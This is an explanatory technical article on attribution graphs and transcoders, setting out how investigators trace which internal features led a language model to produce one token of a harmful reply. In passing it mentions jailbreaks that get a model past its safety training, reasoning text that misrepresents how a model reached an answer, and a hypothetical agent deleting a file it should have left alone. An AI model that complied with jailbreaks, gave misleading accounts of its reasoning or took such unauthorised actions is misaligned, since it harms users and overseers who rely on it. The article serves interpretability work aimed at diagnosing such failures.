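# How much of a single harmful AI output an attribution graph explains

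## How an attribution graph stands in for a language model

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) of its output. Its nodes represent things that were active inside the model as it processed the prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each node raised or lowered the next one. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the method in March 2025. Other groups have since rebuilt it for models whose weights anyone can download.

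When a chat model begins to give instructions that its developer trained it to refuse, an attribution graph of that reply maps a substitute network rather than the one that wrote the reply. Researchers build the substitute for that single prompt out of more readable parts, in a way that guarantees the same output on that prompt. The graph therefore explains the harmful reply only indirectly, through the substitute.

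### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and puts out one new token at a time. It first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, the token's embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the list at every token position. Because layers only add, the list at a position is always the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they speak of layers "reading from" it and "writing to" it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), write the work of layer $l$ at token $t$ as two additions:

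$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\ x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The first line describes attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ assigns a weight to every position up to $t$, and these weights form its attention pattern. The head then adds to position $t$ a blend of information from the positions with large weights. The second line describes the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and writes a fixed vector back to the stream, scaled by the result. The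 model also rescales the input to each of these two steps to a standard size, which is called normalization.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives that token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs again. A 300-token reply takes 300 runs, and an attribution graph covers one of them.

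### Why neurons make awkward nodes

The original model computes with neurons, but a graph with neurons as its nodes would be hard to interpret because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper of the Anthropic project, calls this mismatch between neurons and concepts a major impediment to understanding language models.

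The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines as a network representing more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than $m$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Reading one concept then picks up traces of the others, which Shi and colleagues call interference. Interference does little harm as long as each concept is rare. For example, a single number can store two rare concepts, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. Because the two almost never occur together, a decoder that treats the signs separately recovers both nearly perfectly, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

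Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. A network could give every concept its own perpendicular direction, and if those directions were not aligned with individual neurons, each neuron would still respond to a mixture of concepts. In either case, the remedy is to look for directions that separate concepts better than individual neurons do.

### Transcoders

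A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP layer using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active it is on a given input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the transcoder's output in proportion to that activity. Analysts name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. A feature might be active on mentions of Texas or promote the token "Austin".

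The plain version is the per-layer transcoder (PLT). Let $x^\ell$ be the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ its true output. In the form that Dunefsky and colleagues used, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitated output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell + b_{enc}^\ell\right), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell a^\ell + b_{dec}^\ell$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes $\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \|a^\ell\|_1$: the squared error of the imitation, plus a charge on the total activity of the features.

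The sparse autoencoder, an older tool, has the same architecture as a transcoder but reconstructs its own input. It gives a readable description of the residual stream at one point in the model, but doesn't show how the MLP turns one description into the next, so connecting a feature before the MLP to a feature after it still requires tracing through the neurons. Circuit tracing uses transcoders because they replace this step by mapping the MLP's input to its output.

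Anthropic's papers use a more elaborate design, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Ameisen and colleagues define it by

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature. The sum on the right distinguishes this design from a PLT. For example, the imitation of layer 10's output uses active features from layers 1 to 10, and each of those layers has its own decoder matrix for writing to layer 10.

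Training adjusts the encoders and decoders while the original model stays as it is. The quantity it minimizes is the sum of two losses. One is for reconstruction:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

In words, take the gap between imitated and true MLP output at each layer, square it and add up the layers. The other loss is for sparsity:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

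Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, and $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The penalty on each active feature depends on its activation times the length of its decoders, so shrinking the activation and lengthening the decoders to match does not reduce it. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the loss than a moderately active one, so the loss roughly counts active features. The researcher chooses the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. A larger $\lambda$ results in fewer active features but a less accurate imitation. In the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their small research model, an average of 88 features out of 10 million were active on a token, with a reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

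The extra decoders make the graphs shorter. In a transformer a concept often persists over many layers, and a PLT needs a new feature for it at each one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete an analogy between capitals by supplying the country that goes with Copenhagen. The PLT graph contained a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, all of which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. A shorter graph is easier for an investigator to work with, and there is less risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But the original model has no connections that skip layers in this way. In the same example the PLT graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the CLT graph did not show. If the original model does work like that, the CLT graph represents it less accurately than the PLT graph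 does.

CLTs also take more computing resources than PLTs because they need more decoder matrices. PLTs need one matrix per layer, while the number for a CLT grows with the square of the depth. The research model has 17 layers with an MLP, so it needs 17 matrices for PLTs and 153 for a CLT. Most open transcoders for larger models are PLTs for this reason.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes it less clear how much either kind adds to plain neurons. It examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features nearly copy a single neuron, with encoder and decoder both closely aligned to it. These "neuron features" account for over half of all feature activations in late layers, but there are few of them in early layers. They are also the features most likely to recur when a transcoder is retrained from a different random start. In a transcoder with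 about 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and about 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, neuron features made up only about half of those that recurred. Because many features did not recur, a node in an investigator's graph may partly reflect the transcoder's training run as well as the original model. Transcoders still clearly outperform neurons on narrow concepts. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature selected for a phrase was active on it in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

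### Three models that are easy to confuse

With a full set of transcoders in hand, there are three networks to keep apart.

The replacement model is a copy of the original model, the one that produced the harmful output, with transcoders in place of every MLP layer. It can run on any prompt, and its attention heads work as usual on the inputs they receive. Small errors in an early layer change the input to the next, whose transcoder then receives activations unlike those in its training data, and the errors can compound. Even the largest replacement model for Anthropic's research model matched the original's most likely next token only about half the time. If an investigator ran a replacement model on the prompt behind a harmful output, it might well produce a different token from the one they wanted to explain.

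The local replacement model gets around this by covering only one prompt. The investigator runs the original model on that prompt and records the true output of each MLP layer, the attention patterns and the normalization factors. The transcoders replace the MLP layers, as before, but a correction at every token and layer adds back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's imitation. Attention patterns and normalization factors stay fixed at their recorded values. The resulting network produces exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because the corrections were calculated for it.

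| | Original model | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of each MLP layer | nothing, it has its own neurons | transcoder features | transcoder features plus the recorded error |
| Attention patterns and normalization | computed for each prompt | computed for each prompt | fixed at the original's values |
| Valid for | any prompt | any prompt | one prompt |
| Next token on that prompt | the harmful one | possibly another | the harmful one, by construction |

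The attribution graph is a graph of the local replacement model. Fixing attention and normalization removes every nonlinearity except those inside the features, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the graph's edges. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, stress that the computed effects are exact as long as the attention patterns and normalization are held fixed.

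The correction makes the outputs match however poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence for the graph. If no feature in the transcoder were ever active and its output were always zero, the correction would equal the entire output of the MLP layer. The local replacement model would still reproduce the harmful token exactly, while explaining nothing about the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. Mechanistic faithfulness, their term for whether the local replacement model and the original model reach the shared output by the same steps, has to be tested separately, by disturbing both networks and comparing what happens.

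### The four kinds of node

An attribution graph contains:

- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each position, so that a feature active on three tokens appears three times;
- error nodes, which hold the corrections described above and have outputs but no inputs;
- logit nodes, also called output nodes, for the candidate next tokens that the graph is to explain.

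In the standard method, the edges include the information that attention heads move between positions, and the heads have no nodes of their own. A 50-token prompt with roughly a hundred active features per token yields about 5,000 feature nodes. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so analysts always work with a reduced version of the graph.

In a harmless example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion to the methods paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, the embedding of "Dallas" feeds features for Texas. Those features, together with features for naming a capital, feed features that raise the logit of "Austin". A second path runs more directly from Dallas to Austin, as if the model had also memorized the answer.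 Because the graph describes a local replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it by swapping the Texas features for California ones in the original model, which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

### From the first transcoder circuits to the tools of 2026

Other researchers had proposed transcoders before 2024 without pursuing them. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on three models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and showed how to trace circuits through the transcoders. They also judged 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, so the transcoder was more useful for tracing circuits without being harder to interpret.

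Anthropic published its two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the CLT-based attribution graph and tested it mainly on an 18-layer research model. The companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a CLT with 30 million features. Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, so outsiders needed their own tools and transcoders. On 29 May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the first of these, a software library for open models with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. In a joint report the same year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode found that independent versions of the method reproduced many of the original results, including the two-step path from Dallas to Austin in a far smaller model. They also counted over 7,000 graphs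 that visitors had generated on Neuronpedia.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) described the library in November 2025, when it could handle models of up to 14 billion parameters. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) released a large set of transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the set covers every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters but includes CLTs only for the two smallest. In 2026, Hanna and Ameisen used the library to trace how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a noun they have yet to write, in what was then the largest study of this kind on open models. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia could also draw graphs with attention nodes, so far for only one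 model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

An investigator who wants to build a graph has to check first whether transcoders exist for the model in question. The documentation of the *circuit-tracer* package lists these:

| Original model | Parameters | Open transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | PLT and CLT |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | PLT and CLT |
| Qwen-3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | PLT |
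| Gemma-3 | 270 million to 27 billion | PLT |
| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | CLT |

For a model outside the list, someone with access to its weights has to train the transcoders. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their open library to train a CLT for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with 65,536 features in each of its 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. The recorded activations would have filled about 20 terabytes of disk, but compression reduced that to about 4.

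## Choosing which token of the harmful output to explain

A harmful reply can run to tens or thousands of tokens, but an attribution graph accounts for the logits at only one position. To build a graph for the twelfth token of a reply, an investigator gives the model the entire conversation followed by the reply's first eleven tokens. The text has to match what the model originally received, including any system prompt and the markers that separate the speakers. Those eleven tokens become embedding nodes in the graph, like the tokens of the user's request. Embedding nodes have no inputs, so the graph can show that the eleventh token raised the logit of the twelfth, but not why the model wrote the eleventh.

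### Finding where the reply could have gone another way

The probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens are a cheap place to start, since a single run over the finished text yields all of them. For a prompt $x$ and a reply of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the log-probability of the whole reply is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

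Each term with its sign reversed is the token's surprise, which is zero for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Take a reply of five tokens:

| Token | Probability given all earlier text | Surprise ($-\ln p$) | Share of total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1% |

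The whole reply had a probability of about 3.8%, but after the first token, the other four had a 75% chance of following exactly as they did. A different reply would therefore most likely have differed at the first token.

The first token's low probability does not make it the cause of the harm. Suppose the token was "Certainly", with a probability of 5%, and the model gave most of the remaining 95% to "Sure" and "Here". The model would then probably have complied whichever token came up, and the low probability reflects only a choice of words. A token with a probability of 0.98 can also carry the entire harmful content. Long replies usually contain some unlikely tokens anyway. If there is a 1% chance of an odd word at each step, a reply of 300 tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

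A better test is to swap the token and see how the rest of the text changes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) defines a forking token as one whose replacement with another token leads to a very different outcome. The procedure records the most likely alternatives at each position in the original reply. It then substitutes each alternative, samples several continuations and weights their outcomes by probability. For a harmful reply, the investigator would classify each continuation as complying or refusing, and look for positions where the share that comply changes sharply.

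The drawback is the amount of computation required. With 300 positions, five alternatives at each and 20 continuations per alternative, the model has to write 30,000 continuations. *Forking Fast* (2026) reduces this by pooling neighboring positions, because the mix of outcomes usually changes little except at a few abrupt breaks. It reports a roughly fourfold reduction with no loss of accuracy in locating the forking points.

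*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty and swapping as ways to choose tokens for circuit tracing. The paper's method is meant to detect written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. It first discards the positions where the model was most certain of the next token. For each remaining candidate, it replaces the token, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how far the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions shift. Compared with using both signals, choosing tokens by uncertainty alone lowered the detector's accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points across four datasets, and choosing by the swap test alone lowered it by 6.5 points. This task is quite different from explaining harmful replies, but the result supports using probabilities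 to shortlist tokens and swaps to choose among them.

### What each target can explain

The first token of the reply is the simplest target because the model has not yet written anything, so every embedding node in the graph belongs to the conversation before the reply. If the model opened with "Certainly", the graph can show which parts of the request favored that opening. But many openings do not determine whether the model will comply. In Zenity Labs' *Appendix*, a post that applies attribution graphs to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), a small Qwen-3 model began one reply with "I understand" and then partly complied. The same model also began a refusal with "I", so a graph for that token would not have distinguished the partial compliance from the refusal.

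The first token can also depend on words the model has yet to write. When Hanna and Ameisen traced the choice of "an" in a sentence about someone who handles financial records, they found active features for "accountant", the next word. A graph for the opening of a harmful reply might likewise contain features for its later content. Such planning seems short-range, at least in the models they studied, which had up to 14 billion parameters. When those models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but the rhyme did not affect the words leading up to it.

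If the reply opens neutrally, a better target is the token where complying and refusing first diverge. It might be the word after "I", or a "However" that follows two sentences of warnings. A graph at this position comes closest to explaining why the model complied. However, its inputs now include the reply's own earlier words, so if it traces the choice mainly to a friendly first sentence, the investigator needs another graph to explain that sentence. A reply may also have several such positions, which is one reason to trace it at more than one token, as Lindsey and colleagues did with a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

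An investigator who wants to know how the model produced a dangerous fact should target the first harmful detail instead. The graph may show how the model recalled or worked out the detail, much as the graph for "Austin" showed a step through Texas. It will probably reveal little about why the model didn't refuse, because the preceding text already contains part of a compliant reply. The detail may even have a probability close to 1 given that text.

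All three targets share the problem that much of what raises a token's logit also raises the logits of competing tokens. Hanna and Ameisen found that only a small share of the influence in their graphs flowed through the planning features, even when the model correctly chose "an". They suggest that much of the rest came from features that favor articles in general and so raise both "a" and "an". Similarly, features that mark the start of an assistant's reply could account for most of the influence in a graph for "Certainly", even though they would be just as active before a refusal.

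The remedy is a contrastive target, the difference between two logits. If $z_c$ is the logit of a complying opening and $z_r$ that of a refusing one, and $p_c$ and $p_r$ are their probabilities, then

$$z_c - z_r = \ln \frac{p_c}{p_r}$$

A feature that raises both logits by the same amount cancels out, leaving only what changes the difference between them. The calculation is as exact as for a single logit, because the investigator just takes the difference between the vectors that the model uses to score the two tokens.

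Zenity Labs used "Certainly" minus "I" as the target for two nearly identical harmful requests, one of which the model refused. In the graph for the refused request, the strongest negative contribution came from a feature that promotes "I", which mostly restates the model's choice of token. That feature received input from another that is active on expressions of regret, which begins to explain the choice. Error nodes also contributed to the target, and in both graphs only about a third of the influence on the output traced back to prompt tokens.

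A contrastive target shows why "Certainly" scored higher than "I", but not why either token was likely, and it leaves out every other opening. If most of the probability of complying was on "Sure", the comparison uses the wrong pair. The investigator should first look at the full list of likely tokens, then sample continuations to check that the two chosen tokens lead to different outcomes.

### Sampling, and why default settings can miss the token

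The software that runs a model usually draws the next token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A graph can show why a token had a 3% probability, for example by identifying the features that kept it from being far lower, but not why the token was drawn in a particular conversation. If the draw had produced a refusal instead, the model's activations up to that point would have been identical, and so would the graph. For a developer, this limitation matters less than it may seem, because the probability is what needs explaining. If a million users send the same request, a 3% chance produces about 30,000 harmful openings.

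The sampling settings also affect how likely the token was. Most software divides the logits by a number called the temperature before it turns them into probabilities. Suppose at temperature 1 the refusing token has a probability of 92% and the harmful one 3%, a ratio of about 31 to 1. At temperature 0.5 the ratio becomes roughly 940 to 1. The graph is the same in both cases, because it explains the logits before they are divided by the temperature. An investigator therefore needs the original sampling settings as well as the text.

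Rare tokens can also be left out of the graph. By default, the *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues attributes only from the ten most likely next tokens, or from as many as it takes to cover 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. Suppose the model gives 92% to "I", 3.5% to "Sorry" and 3% to "Certainly", and then samples "Certainly". The first two tokens cover 95.5%, so the token that began the harmful reply has no node in the graph. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically writes descriptions of attribution graphs, starts by default from the top five logits, which would include "Certainly" but not a token ranked sixth.

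Raising the limits brings the token back but gives it little weight. Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's importance as its average influence on the logits, weighted by their probabilities. With the numbers above, "I" counts about thirty times as much as "Certainly". When the software then reduces the graph to its most important nodes, it will mostly keep those that explain a refusal the model did not give.

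It is safer to name the harmful token, or the contrast, as the only target. According to Decode Research's *Releases*, the change log of *circuit-tracer*, version 0.4.0 added this option in February 2026, and earlier versions accepted only the most likely tokens as targets. Hanna and colleagues had already described attribution from logit differences in November 2025. Someone judging an older graph should check that it includes the harmful token.

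### Long conversations, reasoning text and agent transcripts

A later target token has more text before it, and the number of active features grows in proportion to that text. At about a hundred active features per token, a 75-token prompt yields 7,500 feature nodes, which is the default maximum in the *circuit-tracer* documentation. A 2,000-token transcript would yield about 200,000, so the default would keep fewer than 4% of them. An investigator can raise the maximum but would soon run short of memory. Keeping all 200,000 nodes would require a table of 40 billion possible edges, or about 160 gigabytes at four bytes each.

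Online tools have had tighter limits. When Neuronpedia added graphs for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, it accepted prompts of at most 64 tokens, with plans to raise the limit (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). A system prompt alone can be longer than 64 tokens.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the length of the output is harder to handle and the target is harder to choose. The model may decide to comply during its reasoning, hundreds of tokens before the visible reply begins. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a separate graph for each step of a model's written reasoning to detect mistakes. They discarded every step after the first mistake, because a later step can be valid arithmetic on a wrong number, which makes it unclear whether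 to call the step correct. Similarly, once a model has committed to a harmful plan, later tokens may be ordinary continuations of it, so the earliest commitment is usually the more informative target. Zhao and colleagues consider their method too computationally intensive to be a practical checker, even with a model of 8 billion parameters.

Shen and colleagues ran the same method on four sets of longer reasoning texts, using a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and it ran out of memory on two of them. Their version traces one graph per sentence, from the last of the selected tokens, and includes features only at the selected positions. This cut peak memory by about half and the number of traced tokens by about two-thirds. But a feature at any other position cannot appear in the graph, however much it mattered. In an investigation, the word that triggered the harm could be at one of the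 excluded positions.

The transcript of an agent, a model that works through a task by calling software tools, also contains text the model did not write, such as web pages and tool results. These tokens belong in the context, but the sum of log-probabilities should cover only the model's own output. If an agent deletes a file it should have left alone, the tokens of the delete command may have been nearly certain once the model had written down its plan. The candidate targets are then the token that names the tool and the earlier point where the plan first appears.

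Tracing a late token back to an early one requires following influence through the text between them. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this with a much coarser graph, whose nodes are tokens or sentences rather than features. For each generated token, they score the influence of all earlier tokens, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1. They then add up the influence along the paths that lead back to the prompt.

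Suppose the first token of a reply depends 70% on prompt token A and 30% on prompt token B, while the second depends 10% on A, 10% on B and 80% on the first reply token. A and B have equal direct influence on the second token, but if we also count their influence through the first token, A's share is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 and B's is 0.34. On models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, counting indirect influence like this improved measures of how well the scores matched the model's behavior, with average gains of up to 40%. According to the review of related methods in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), FlashTrace also follows influence back through generated tokens, for a limited number of steps, and can start from a whole span of output.

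An investigator can use such a map to choose which earlier positions to examine with their own feature-level graphs. The map cannot replace those graphs, because it doesn't show what happened inside the model at each step. Discarding negative scores also hides any text that pushed the model toward refusing.

Little research has measured how the fidelity of feature-level graphs changes with prompt length, but there are reasons to expect it to fall. A longer prompt has more positions at which the transcoders can make errors, and the model relies more on attention to fetch information from far back, while the standard graph takes attention patterns as fixed. On the two datasets where both methods could run, Shen and colleagues' detector performed better with selected tokens than the method that traced every position. But they were measuring how well a classifier spotted misleading reasoning,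 and a smaller graph can help a classifier without being a more accurate account of the model. An investigator studying a harmful token deep in a long transcript therefore has to measure fidelity on that transcript rather than rely on scores from short prompts.

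## Measuring how closely the replacement model matches the original

An investigator can measure a replacement model's fidelity layer by layer or across the whole network. For the first, the investigator runs the original model and compares each MLP layer's output with the transcoder's imitation of it. For the second, the investigator runs the replacement model on its own, without corrections, and compares its next-token predictions with the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these comparisons reconstruction and replacement, and show that a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Neither uses the local replacement model, whose corrections guarantee that it matches the original.

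### Reconstruction error

A common measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, define it for layer $\ell$ as

$$\text{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|y^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell\|^2\right]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens and $\bar{y}^\ell$ is the layer's mean output. A perfect imitation scores 0%. A transcoder that ignored its input and always returned the mean would score 100%, and a worse one can score more. The overall figure is usually the average over layers. Some papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

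Other papers divide the error by the size of the whole output instead of its variation around the mean, and some don't square the error. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which replaced both the MLP and the attention layers of a chess model, gives the average length of the error divided by the average length of the output. This ratio was below 0.3 for every layer, while explained variance was above 0.6, so the FVU could be as high as 0.4.

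A transcoder's reported error depends on the formula used. Suppose a layer's output has an average squared length of 100, of which 80 comes from the mean and 20 from variation around it, and the transcoder's average squared error is 8. The error is then 8% of the squared length, about 28% of the length (after taking square roots), and 40% of the variance. Anyone comparing two transcoders has to check that the papers used the same formula.

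Squared measures also make errors look small. At an FVU of 25%, the typical error is half the output's typical distance from its mean.

FVU weights errors in every direction equally, although later layers may depend heavily on some directions and not at all on others. A low FVU also doesn't show that the features correspond to anything in the original model. In one type of transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, features that weren't copies of individual neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions. Shi and colleagues point to a related result, in which sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random start scored close to fully trained ones on several tests of feature quality.

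### Active features per token

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. It should be reported with every error figure, because a transcoder can usually lower its error by using more features at once. Zhuo and colleagues trained a series of CLTs, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the number of active features lowered the FVU by about 9% of its value, and doubling the number of available features lowered it by about 11%. If the trend for available features continued, halving the FVU would take roughly 75 times as many of them.

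Some papers report L0 for the whole model and others for a single layer. The main CLT of Zhuo and colleagues has a total L0 of 360 across 36 layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski list an L0 of 44, measured at a single layer, for an open PLT of a Qwen-3 model of the same size. If the other layers are similar, the PLT's total is about 1,600 features per token, over four times as many as the CLT uses.

The number of available features can also be misleading, because some of them may never be active. In a CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained with the JumpReLU design, 41.2% of the features were never active in the last 8.2 million tokens of training.

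### Agreement on the next token

The simplest test of the whole replacement model is how often its most likely next token matches the original's. This test can be too harsh when two tokens are almost tied, since a tiny error can swap them. It can also be too lenient, because it counts a match whether the replacement model gives the token a probability of 90% or 30%. If the original produced the harmful token through random sampling when another token was more likely, top-token agreement doesn't test the harmful token.

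Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities. If the original model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the replacement model gives it $Q(v)$, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Each token's term is weighted by its probability in the original model, so a rare token has little effect on the total. Take a model that usually refuses a request, and two replacement models for it:

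| | "I" (refuses) | "Sorry" (refuses) | "Certainly" (complies) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 5% | 3% | 0 |
| Replacement model A | 94.7% | 5% | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| Replacement model B | 75% | 22% | 3% | 0.11 |

Both replacement models agree with the original on the top token, and A has the lower KL divergence. But A gives "Certainly", the token an investigator would want to explain, only a tenth of its original probability, while B keeps that probability unchanged. An investigator therefore needs to check the harmful token's own probability as well as the summary measures.

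Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that a replacement model can match the original's predictions more closely while reconstructing its MLP outputs less accurately. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, at most 128 per token, and trained a linear map to adjust their combined output. The resulting replacement models had a lower KL divergence than those built from transcoders, but a higher FVU. Adding more trainable parts lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct does not affect the model's behavior. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because they trained the linear map directly on KL divergence, and standard transcoders are not trained that way. Even so, a transcoder with a lower FVU may not predict the original's next token any better.

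### What published transcoders achieve

For Anthropic's two largest CLTs of 2025, Ameisen and colleagues report normalized reconstruction errors of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for the research model. The Haiku CLT's error was nearly twice as large even though it had three times as many features and more than twice as many active on each token.

Ameisen and colleagues do not say how they normalized the error. Their training loss was the squared error, so the figures are probably ratios of squared lengths. If so, the error vector was typically about 47% as long as the true output for Haiku ($\sqrt{0.217} \approx 0.47$) and about 34% as long for the research model.

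In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues at ByteDance released a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each token, the CLT's Cross-Layer TopK design ranks the features from all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest. This lets the CLT use more features for layers that are harder to imitate. Its overall FVU was 27.07%, compared with 32.17% for a JumpReLU CLT that used 452 features per token.

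| Original model | Features in the CLT | L0, whole model | Reported error | Square root of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, Cross-Layer TopK | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.07% (FVU) | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU | 1.2 million | 452 | 32.17% (FVU) | 57% |

The table's scores for Anthropic's and ByteDance's CLTs aren't comparable, because the models, the test texts and possibly the formulas differ. The two Qwen rows allow a fair comparison of designs. Zhuo and colleagues found that the better reconstruction also led to somewhat better graph scores.

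The results by layer matter more to an investigator than the average. When every layer was limited to 10 active features, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averaged 27.64%, but it was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Cross-Layer TopK moved features from the last layers to the middle ones, but this lowered the FVU in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and made the last nine layers slightly worse. The middle layers are also where Ameisen and colleagues usually find the more abstract features, rather than features tied to particular input or output tokens. An average can therefore understate the error in the part of the graph that is most likely to explain why a model complied.

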